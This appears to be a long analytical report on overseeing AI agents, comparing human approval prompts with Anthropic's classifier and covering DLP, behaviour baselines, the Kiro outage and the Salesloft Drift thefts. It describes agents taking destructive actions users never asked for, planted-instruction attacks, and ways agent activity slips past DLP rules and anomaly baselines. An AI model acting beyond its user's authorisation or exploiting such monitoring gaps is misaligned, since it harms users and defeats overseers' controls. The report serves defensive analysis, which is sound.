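The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands were blocked by both, by each alone, and by neither.

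| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue. It resembles the push-prompt fatigue that let an attacker into Uber, except that here nobody was trying to wear the reviewer down.

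Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. About 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The company looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

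### How much the figures prove

Anthropic built the classifier and sells the product it runs in. It also says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. This makes the details of the experiment more important, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Developers protecting their own databases would probably check more carefully and would know which files mattered. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for careful professionals, although developers on a deadline have reasons to hurry that paid testers lack.

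The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, because testers who saw the dangerous command early worked in the same environment as those who saw it late. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Some of the fall could therefore be due to which testers were still clicking by then rather than to fatigue.

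The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The contrast with plans is more informative, since it shows that the same users do reject some things. But people can reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently.

The figures on flagged sessions come from real work, but users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier tasks. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share of its flagged sessions falls even if auto mode is no safer.

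The classifier did worse in an earlier test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In those it missed, the classifier usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

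Some of the 52 cases came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do catch some of these mistakes. The company wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in its August announcement it still recommends that users review such changes themselves.

A reviewer can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything, so false alarms matter too. The March classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic gives no equivalent figure for the testers.

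The programmer Simon Willison responded the day after the August announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier. He worries more about planted instructions than about accidents. Anthropic had commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such classifier could recognise a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

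### How developers oversee agents at work

Independent studies suggest that developers do pay attention to their agents, though often not at the moment of approval. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who chose to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of turns (a turn is one request and the agent's response). The agent stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3% of turns.

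Most of the objections came after the agent had finished. Users interrupted it during the work on about 4.5% of turns. Late correction works well enough for code, which a developer can rewrite before anyone uses it, but it doesn't restore a file that a command has deleted. The 50% figure is an estimate, because a language model labelled most of the objections, and it covers only developers who were early adopters.

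Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how carefully they reviewed their agents' code and approved their agents' actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance, so how carefully developers reviewed code did little to predict how carefully they handled approval prompts.

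Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or bad practice were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The habits are self-reported, and the data can't show whether the awareness or the habit came first, but the results give little support for awareness training as the main remedy.

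Part of the difference between code and commands may be that a reviewer can read code to see what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains, so even a patient reviewer can't tell from the prompt whether it is safe.

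Reviewers can also come to approve more readily over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

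Improvements in the agents could also explain the change. Developers of all four main agents in the study released updates during the period, and a reviewer who sees better code should approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points towards habit, but they had no direct measure of code quality and don't claim to have settled the matter.

Researchers who study security warnings use the term habituation for the way people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on habituation, along with findings that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. Based on its own interviews with 18 software practitioners and survey of 115, the paper warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a tool learns from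 the clicks of a tired user, it may treat her approvals as lasting permission to delete things.

### What reviewers catch when they expect trouble

People do much better in experiments where bad requests are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Many of the harmful requests looked innocent. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a report. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the agent built the report from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

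Some volunteers saw only a short description of the next action. Others also saw the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. A third group saw the same facts, arranged around the combined effect of those steps.

Yan (2026) ran a related experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

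| Study and type of prompt | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompt | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 20 | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, log arranged by effect | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, every action described in plain language | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

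The studies used different tasks and defined bad requests differently, so the table can't isolate the reason for the gap. Part of the reason is probably that reviewers who have just refused one request look harder at the next, while those who have approved fifty harmless commands expect the next one to be harmless too. Real work is closer to the second case. The higher figures therefore show how well people can review requests when they are alert and have good evidence, not how well they usually will.

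Better evidence also takes longer to read. The median decision in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with the log arranged by effect. At 200 requests a day, that adds up to 54 minutes with the description and 1 hour 51 minutes with the log. The extra information clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether rearranging it did. After statistical adjustment, the arranged log cut harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain one, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

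Sending the reviewer fewer requests would leave more time for each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and concludes that a system which refers more actions to her can be the less safe one. The tester study's figures give a rough illustration. Suppose that an agent makes 100 requests, ten of them dangerous, and that the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous ones among her first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If she sees all 100, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, she catches on average

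5 × 0.17 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.1.

If a filter sends the reviewer only the ten dangerous requests, she catches 1.7 of them on average. That is still a poor result, although in practice she might soon notice that every request was alarming.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation for careless approval, however, because fewer prompts don't guarantee more care. Some of Yan's participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow it, forbid it, or have the assistant ask every time. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action, yet they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested behaviour. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel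 that they had already dealt with the risk.

### What a second reviewer adds

A company might respond to these results by requiring two people to approve each command. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches a given command is

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.25.

Three-quarters of the dangerous commands would still get through. Matching the classifier's 89% would take about 15 such reviewers, each reading every prompt.

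The 25% also assumes that the two reviewers work as hard as they would alone. If each relies on the other and catches only half as many commands, or 6.8%, the result is

1 − (1 − 0.068)² ≈ 0.13.

The company now pays two reviewers who together catch slightly fewer problems than one would alone. A second reviewer helps far more when both are good and neither relies on the other. If each independently catches 90% of problems, together they miss one in a hundred instead of ten.

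It is hard to find two reviewers whose mistakes are independent, even when one is a person and the other a machine. In the tester study, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of these, or about 16, but they caught only six. The commands that got past one reviewer were evidently harder for the other as well. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

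### The Kiro outage

Reviewer fatigue seems to have played little part in a failure at Amazon in December 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, has a coding agent called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let the agent make some changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

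The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. The same was true of another incident involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputes this account. It blames the interruption on "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that had broader permissions than it should have. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. The company also told the *Financial Times* that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and that Kiro asks for authorisation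 by default before it acts. It said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, as TechTarget points out in *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Amazon also didn't say whether anyone else approved the change. It says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so some of that access must have been possible without review before.

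The two accounts differ over how much the agent was to blame, but they describe much the same gap in the controls. The agent was working with an engineer's permissions, which allowed a destructive change. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made that change, but the public record can't show whether a person would have chosen to delete the whole environment. Neither account suggests that an overworked colleague approved the change without checking it properly. If the *Financial Times* is right, no colleague had to see the change, so a more attentive one would have made no difference.

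Amazon faced similar questions in March 2026, after four serious incidents on its retail website in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI, and blamed systems that let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. A person made the decision in the AI-related incident, but on the agent's advice, and a second engineer who checked that advice against the same wiki might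 well have agreed.

### When agents sign off for each other

An organisation short of reviewers may be tempted to use agents for both roles, which is already an established design. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites Microsoft guidance that describes financial firms using one agent to prepare a transaction and another to validate it.

Gekker and colleagues explain why sign-off by two agents gives weaker protection than sign-off by two people. Sign-off works because the reviewers know different things and make largely unrelated mistakes. Agents trained on similar data are likely to miss the same problems, and an input that misleads one may well mislead the other. Suppose an agent reviewer misses 10% of bad requests. A second reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would reduce that to 1%, but a second copy of the same model, given the same information, might leave it close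 to 10%, even though the approval log would show two signatures in either case.

It can help to give the reviewer different information from what the agent has. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text of the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions planted on a web page don't reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the material the agent had read, it got worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised. However, the March version of the classifier ran on a Claude model closely related to the agent's, so it may have shared some of the agent's blind spots.

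Such a classifier can catch mistakes well and still not replace a second person, because two-person control exists partly to stop one insider from acting alone. If an employee runs both the agent that requests a payment and the agent that approves it, she has approved her own payment, even if the two models are very different. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* makes the similar point that formally separate roles turn into self-approval when agents can approve one another.

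The payment system can prevent this by tracing each agent to the person responsible for it and refusing any approval that leads back to the requester. This works only if agents have their own identities instead of using an employee's account.

Gekker and colleagues recommend that organisations not rely on agents reviewing agents as a main safeguard. They consider three other safeguards more independent: human review, limits enforced by hardware, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system can't do certain things). They also want approval screens that let reviewers quickly find the riskiest part of a request, because human attention is scarce.

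### Deciding what a person should approve

Suppose a company's agents propose 400 payments a day, three of them above $10,000. A finance manager who spends one minute on each payment needs 6 hours 40 minutes, and by the afternoon she may be catching very little. The verdict on this arrangement is "shifts the burden". If she instead signs off only the three large payments, she can finish in half an hour and still spend ten minutes on each, enough to open the invoice and check the bank details against an earlier payment. The control then holds, provided the payment system cannot release the money without her approval.

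The other 397 payments still need some protection. A cap on their daily total would limit the loss without anyone having to read them, and a classifier could stop some of the mistakes. The company should also make sure the system carries out exactly what the manager approved. Hossain and colleagues propose tying each approval to the exact action and checking again if any detail changes. Otherwise, an agent could get approval to pay one bank account and then send the money to another.

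## Data loss prevention and alerts for unusual behaviour

Nobody can approve every email an employee sends or every file she opens, so organisations allow most of this activity and monitor it with software. Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data leaving the organisation and issues a warning or blocks the transfer. A behaviour baseline is a record of an account's normal activity, which software uses to flag anything unusual.

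Many claims about how AI agents affect these controls come from security vendors and opinion pieces. In TechRadar's *Your security team doesn’t know about half its users*, for example, the chief executive of Menlo Security writes that agents break the assumptions behind both DLP and behavioural analytics. The article gives no measurement of either control failing, and it recommends enforcing security in the browser, which is what Menlo sells. The claim may be right, but the article is weak evidence for it. Better evidence comes from small tests, often run by researchers evaluating their own tools, and from incidents that are only partly documented in public.

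### How DLP decides

According to Microsoft's guide to its DLP product, the software first searches content for keywords or for patterns such as 16 digits in a row. Many harmless numbers also have 16 digits, so it can run a further check, for example whether the last digit matches the one calculated from the others, as it must in a payment card number. A random number has a one in ten chance of passing that test. Related text nearby, such as an expiry date, makes a match more convincing.

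DLP can also read a sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or program has attached to a file. A rule may depend on the destination, and allow an attachment to go to a colleague but not to an outsider. It may also depend on the amount of data. One of Microsoft's examples is an email containing 95 social security numbers sent outside the organisation.

When a rule matches, the software can warn the user, block the action, or block it but let them override the block by giving a reason. Microsoft says success depends as much on training users as on well-tuned rules.

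### What agents do to these signals

Content patterns work partly because people rarely rewrite what they send. An employee sharing a customer list usually attaches the file with every account number intact, because rewriting it would take too long. An agent summarises and rewrites as a normal part of its work, so the same information can leave in a different form. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) examined 200 labelled outputs from AI agents, of which 100 disclosed sensitive content. Exact matching missed 12 of those 100 and caught the rest, so patterns are still useful but have become less reliable.

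Detectors do worse on data whose sensitivity depends on context. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested a detector on 3,262 sensitive values in messages between agents. Before tuning, it found 36.0% of the context-sensitive values, compared with 85.0% in the category it handled best.

Rules about where data may be sent depend less on a human limit than on what people know about their workplace. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see. The recipient works for the company and the file carries no warning, so neither the destination nor the text gives the agent a reason to stop, though a colleague from the personnel department might have recognised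 the file.

Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, wrote 60 cases of this kind and 60 harmless ones, and ran five models on each. Every model carried out between 54 and 59 of the 60 forbidden actions. A content-only DLP check judged 68.8% of the 600 runs correctly, while allowing everything would have been right about half the time. Wu and Gong's own check, which used a map of the organisation's people, documents and rules, judged 93.0% correctly. However, they had removed every clue from the text, which is the hardest case for a content check, and few companies keep such a complete map. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes a similar check outside the agent that considers the sender, recipient, task and labels together, but presents only a design, without a trial.

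Volume thresholds depend on people sending data in batches. Suppose a rule blocks any message with 95 or more social security numbers, and an AI customer service agent writes one letter a minute, each containing one number. It sends 1,440 numbers a day, and if it has mixed up the addresses, every letter goes to the wrong person without triggering the rule. The verdict is "holds if reset", and the reset would count the numbers an account sends per day as well as per message.

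An on-screen warning fails as a deterrent because it relies on somebody reading it and having second thoughts. If the override asks for a reason, an agent can supply one as easily as it fills in the hospital's form. Blocking without an override and changing the data automatically both avoid this problem. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that checks prompts before they reach an outside AI provider. Its software can block a prompt, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the reply. According to the paper, this reduces exposure but doesn't guarantee that no sensitive value gets out.

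### Using a language model to read the context

Pattern matching can't distinguish a live password in a developer's message from one copied from a manual. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested a language model that uses a company's plain-English policy to judge each prompt a developer sends to a coding agent. The model blocked 355 of 368 sensitive prompts (96.5%) and 17 of 559 harmless ones (3.0%).

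The system's performance depends heavily on the model. With the same policy, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, stopped 64.1% of the sensitive prompts and 14.7% of the harmless ones. Park and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, built the test prompts themselves, many of them from templates, so real messages may be harder to judge. The system also checks only what the developer submits, so it doesn't cover a customer file that the agent later opens on its own.

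### The Copilot label fault

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an AI assistant that can search and summarise a user's email and files. Companies can set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Copilot from using anything labelled confidential. In early 2026 that rule failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed "a code issue" in a notice to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

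Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft's notice (CW1226324) is dated 3 February. The Stack, which saw a log of the alerts, reports that Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault, but that the fix had still not reached some customers on 19 February. After receiving the fix, Office365ITPros wrote a labelled email about an invented project and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents.

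Microsoft told The Stack that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that it had updated the configuration for business customers worldwide. It also said its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with the failure of a policy meant to keep these emails away from Copilot. TechInformed notes that public copies of the notices don't give the date the defect appeared or the number of customers and emails affected.

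The case shows that a label protects a file only if every program that reads the file enforces the label. A human assistant going through the Sent Items folder would have seen the word "Confidential" on the message, even with the DLP rule broken. But the fault was an ordinary programming mistake, unrelated to Copilot's speed or stamina. There is no public evidence that any of the emails left the companies concerned, though Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's question about this. A company can guard against a repeat by keeping a labelled test message in each folder and asking Copilot about it after every update.

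### How a behaviour baseline works

DLP might miss a thief who has an employee's password and opens only files that she is allowed to open. A baseline of her usual behaviour could still reveal the thief, who may work at different hours, from a different place or on a different scale.

Microsoft's sign-in monitoring is typical. One of its detections begins by collecting a new user's history for 14 days or ten sign-ins, whichever comes first. Others flag activity from a new country or an unfamiliar device or browser, or access to an unusual number of sensitive files.

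The impossible travel rule is the most direct use of the fact that people have one body. It takes two actions on the same account, divides the distance between them by the time, and asks whether anyone could have travelled that fast. London and Sydney are about 17,000 km apart, so sign-ins half an hour apart imply

17,000 km ÷ 0.5 hours = 34,000 km/h.

An airliner flies at about 900 km/h, so two different people have probably used the account.

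Suppose an employee in London signs in, and ten minutes later her AI agent signs in to the same account from a data centre in Virginia, about 6,000 km away. A person would have to travel at about 36,000 km/h to make both sign-ins, but both are legitimate. The table shows how a permitted agent that runs day and night in such a data centre affects each signal.

| Signal | Human limit that gives it meaning | Effect of the agent |
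|---|---|---|
| Hours | People get tired and sleep | Activity at 3 a.m. is routine |
| Place and travel | A person has one body | The account is active in two places at once |
| Device and browser | A person works at a few machines | Each task may start on a new server |
| Amount | People are slow and get bored | Thousands of files may be a normal day's work |

An agent running on an employee's own laptop looks much like the employee, as it does in the background scoring of website visitors. The location and device are the usual ones, so they trigger no alert, but they no longer show whether the employee is at the keyboard.

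### False alarms or a new normal

If the baseline stays as it was, the agent in Virginia may set off an alert every day, which analysts then have to review. If the baseline adapts, the alerts stop, but the signal may no longer help detect unusual behaviour.

Microsoft's atypical travel detection, which looks for journeys that are unusual for the user, ignores places that other people in the organisation regularly sign in from. A data centre that runs many employees' agents could come to count as one of these places. A sign-in from there would then provide hardly any evidence about who is using the account.

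The same can happen with amounts. Suppose an employee opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of 10. A simple detector might raise an alert at three standard deviations above the average:

40 + 3 × 10 = 70 files.

She then starts using an agent, and over the following months her account averages 2,000 files a day with a standard deviation of 200. The new threshold is

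2,000 + 3 × 200 = 2,600 files.

If someone steals 500 files on an average day, the day's total of 2,500 does not trigger an alert. Before she had the agent, the same theft would have exceeded the threshold about seven times over.

*From Noise to Signal* (2026) calls this problem baseline normalisation and notes that many automated programs behave steadily over long periods, without sharp deviations. The paper relies partly on research from 2013, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure how often today's AI agents cause the problem.

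### The alert arithmetic

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when harmful events are rare. Suppose a company records a million events a day, ten of them harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts

and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts.

About one alert in a hundred is real. If agents raise the total to ten million events and the number of harmful ones stays at ten, the company still gets 9.9 true alerts but about 10,000 false ones, so about one in a thousand is real. At five minutes per alert, the daily review time grows from 84 hours to 834.

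Detecting every harmful event would add only one alert every ten days, so the false alarm rate has to improve. That rate would have to fall to 0.01% to bring false alerts back to 1,000, and to about one in a million for half of the alerts to be real.

A tenfold increase is only an illustration. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a ratio of more than 80 machine identities to every human one. That ratio counts identities, not events, and it includes ordinary programs as well as AI agents. The calculation also assumes that agents cause false alarms at the same rate as people and that an analyst handles each alert separately. If one agent repeats a harmless action ten thousand times, the alerts all have the same cause. Microsoft's DLP product can group alerts by rule and time period, which would save analysts much of the work.

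According to *Rising From the Ashes*, systems that look for malicious insiders already produce far more false positives than analysts can review. It suggests that AI agents could help by considering a person's role and current task. Suppose such an agent dismisses 99% of 10,000 false alerts a day and keeps 95% of the true ones. The analysts would then receive about 100 false alerts and 9.4 true ones a day, which they could read in nine hours. However, the agent would dismiss a real attack roughly every other day.

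The same arithmetic applies to the *PolicyGuard* results. In the test, 40% of prompts were sensitive, but in a real office it might be ten in 10,000. At the measured rates, the system would stop nearly all ten, along with about 300 harmless prompts, so only around 3% of the prompts it stopped would be sensitive.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Software that connects one service to another has long run overnight from data centres, so attacks on it give some idea of what a baseline of normal behaviour can detect when there are no human habits to build it from. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, could connect to a business's customer records in Salesforce. It held OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act in another without a password.

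Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many businesses' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

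CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to an "AI agent" in its headline, but Larsen and colleagues describe attackers using the agent's credentials and don't suggest that Drift's AI decided to take anything. They also don't say whether any victim's DLP or baseline raised an alert, so the case provides no failure rate for either control.

The Drift breach does show that a valid credential can be enough to remove a lot of data, and that impossible-travel alerts are little use for an account that never belonged to a person. A baseline of normal activity might still help, because a sales chat tool has a fairly narrow job and a bulk export could stand out. The Salesforce logs survived, and Google advised customers to search them for unusual activity by the Drift connection. Customers would find it harder to spot unusual activity by a general-purpose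 agent that exports records one day and books flights the next.

### Baselines made for agents

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested whether behaviour alone reveals that an AI agent is running on a Windows laptop. They wrote 12 simple agents, all of which stayed in contact with an AI model and most of which also ran commands. They compared these with nine harmless workloads, including three "behavioural twins" that did the same things but connected to an ordinary service instead of an AI model.

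Two rules that used only the pattern of connections and commands caught nine and ten of the 12 agents, respectively. Both also flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Canale and Soulis' own detector, which also identifies the service at the other end of each connection, flagged none of the harmless workloads and found every agent in at least three of five runs.

These results come from artificial agents on one computer, and the researchers had corrected their detector after seeing some of the same cases. The test also measured whether an agent was present, not whether it was doing harm. The results are reasonable evidence that simple behavioural rules fail to distinguish agents from other software, but they don't show how accurate the new detector would be across a company.

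Microsoft now offers separate baselines for agents that have their own identity on its platform. They flag an agent that opens resources it doesn't normally use, signs in more often than usual, or tries to reach something it isn't authorised to use. They don't include a travel rule. Microsoft runs all of these detections offline, not at sign-in, so somebody still has to react in time. An agent that uses an employee's account has no separate identity, so its activity can't be compared with its own past behaviour.

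Past behaviour may also be the wrong baseline for judging an agent's actions. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that some actions are anomalous only in relation to the task. Opening 2,000 invoices is normal for an agent preparing an audit but alarming for one booking a meeting room. Some methods in the survey therefore assess an agent's proposed action alongside the user's request.

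That requires access to the user's request, which a company may not have if it buys the agent from a vendor. *TraceAegis* (2025) proposes a method that needs only a record of the agent's tool calls, in order, with their inputs and outputs, which a company can collect at its own network gateway. Such a record could reveal an unusual sequence of steps. But if the agent often opens invoices, the record may not show that this time the user had only asked for a meeting room.

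## Controls that depend on someone reacting in time

An alert protects a system only if somebody can act on it before the harm is complete. The reaction window is the time between the start of a harmful action and the moment someone stops it. As a rule of thumb,

damage = rate of harm × reaction window.

Suppose a refund clerk misreads a rule and wrongly pays out $20 every five minutes. Her supervisor checks the totals once an hour and phones her if they look odd, so the shop loses about $240 at most. An AI agent that makes the same mistake once a second pays out $72,000 in that hour. To keep the loss at $240, the supervisor would have to notice the problem and stop the agent within 12 seconds.

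The formula assumes that harm continues at a steady rate and ends when somebody steps in, which isn't true of all harm. A program can delete a database in one step, so stopping it afterward saves nothing, and a company can't recall data that a thief has already copied.

Many ordinary controls, unlike approval prompts, let an action begin and rely on someone having enough time to stop it. A bank monitors card payments and phones the customer about any that look strange. A factory has a stop button. Companies set deadlines for installing security fixes on the assumption that attackers need time to turn news of a flaw into a working attack. These controls worked partly because the people causing harm were about as slow as the people responding.

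### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock markets met this problem years before AI agents existed, because trading firms had already automated much of their work. Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

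The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but a change in 2005 broke the count, and Knight didn't retest the code. In late July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

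When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. The final loss works out at

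$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute.

This is an average. The loss didn't build up evenly, because it also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

### The warnings Knight missed

Knight's first warning came at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30 and the bad trades began. The disaster itself lasted about half that long. One of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and described an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

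Senior staff did notice trouble at the opening, when they saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the systems couldn't match to an order. Knight had given this account a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders. The main monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it. It raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. On average, the unwanted positions grew by

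($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second.

At that pace the account would have passed its limit within the first second, before anyone could have read the number on the screen.

The longest delay came after someone had noticed the problem. Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running the old code too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. If staff had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $51 million, assuming the average rate of loss.

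A reaction window includes the time to notice, understand, decide and act. An assessor who measures only how quickly alerts arrive could miss most of that time. Letting staff disconnect a system before they know what is wrong with it can shorten the window far more than a better alarm would.

### Checks before the order leaves

The SEC had already adopted a rule for this kind of failure, the market access rule of November 2010. It requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange to have controls designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer over a pre-set financial limit, and orders whose price, size or duplication suggests a mistake. Software has to make these checks before an order reaches the market, so a person doesn't need to react.

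It makes a great difference whether a check comes before the action or shortly after. If software compares the total with a limit at regular intervals, the worst case is roughly

limit + rate of harm × interval.

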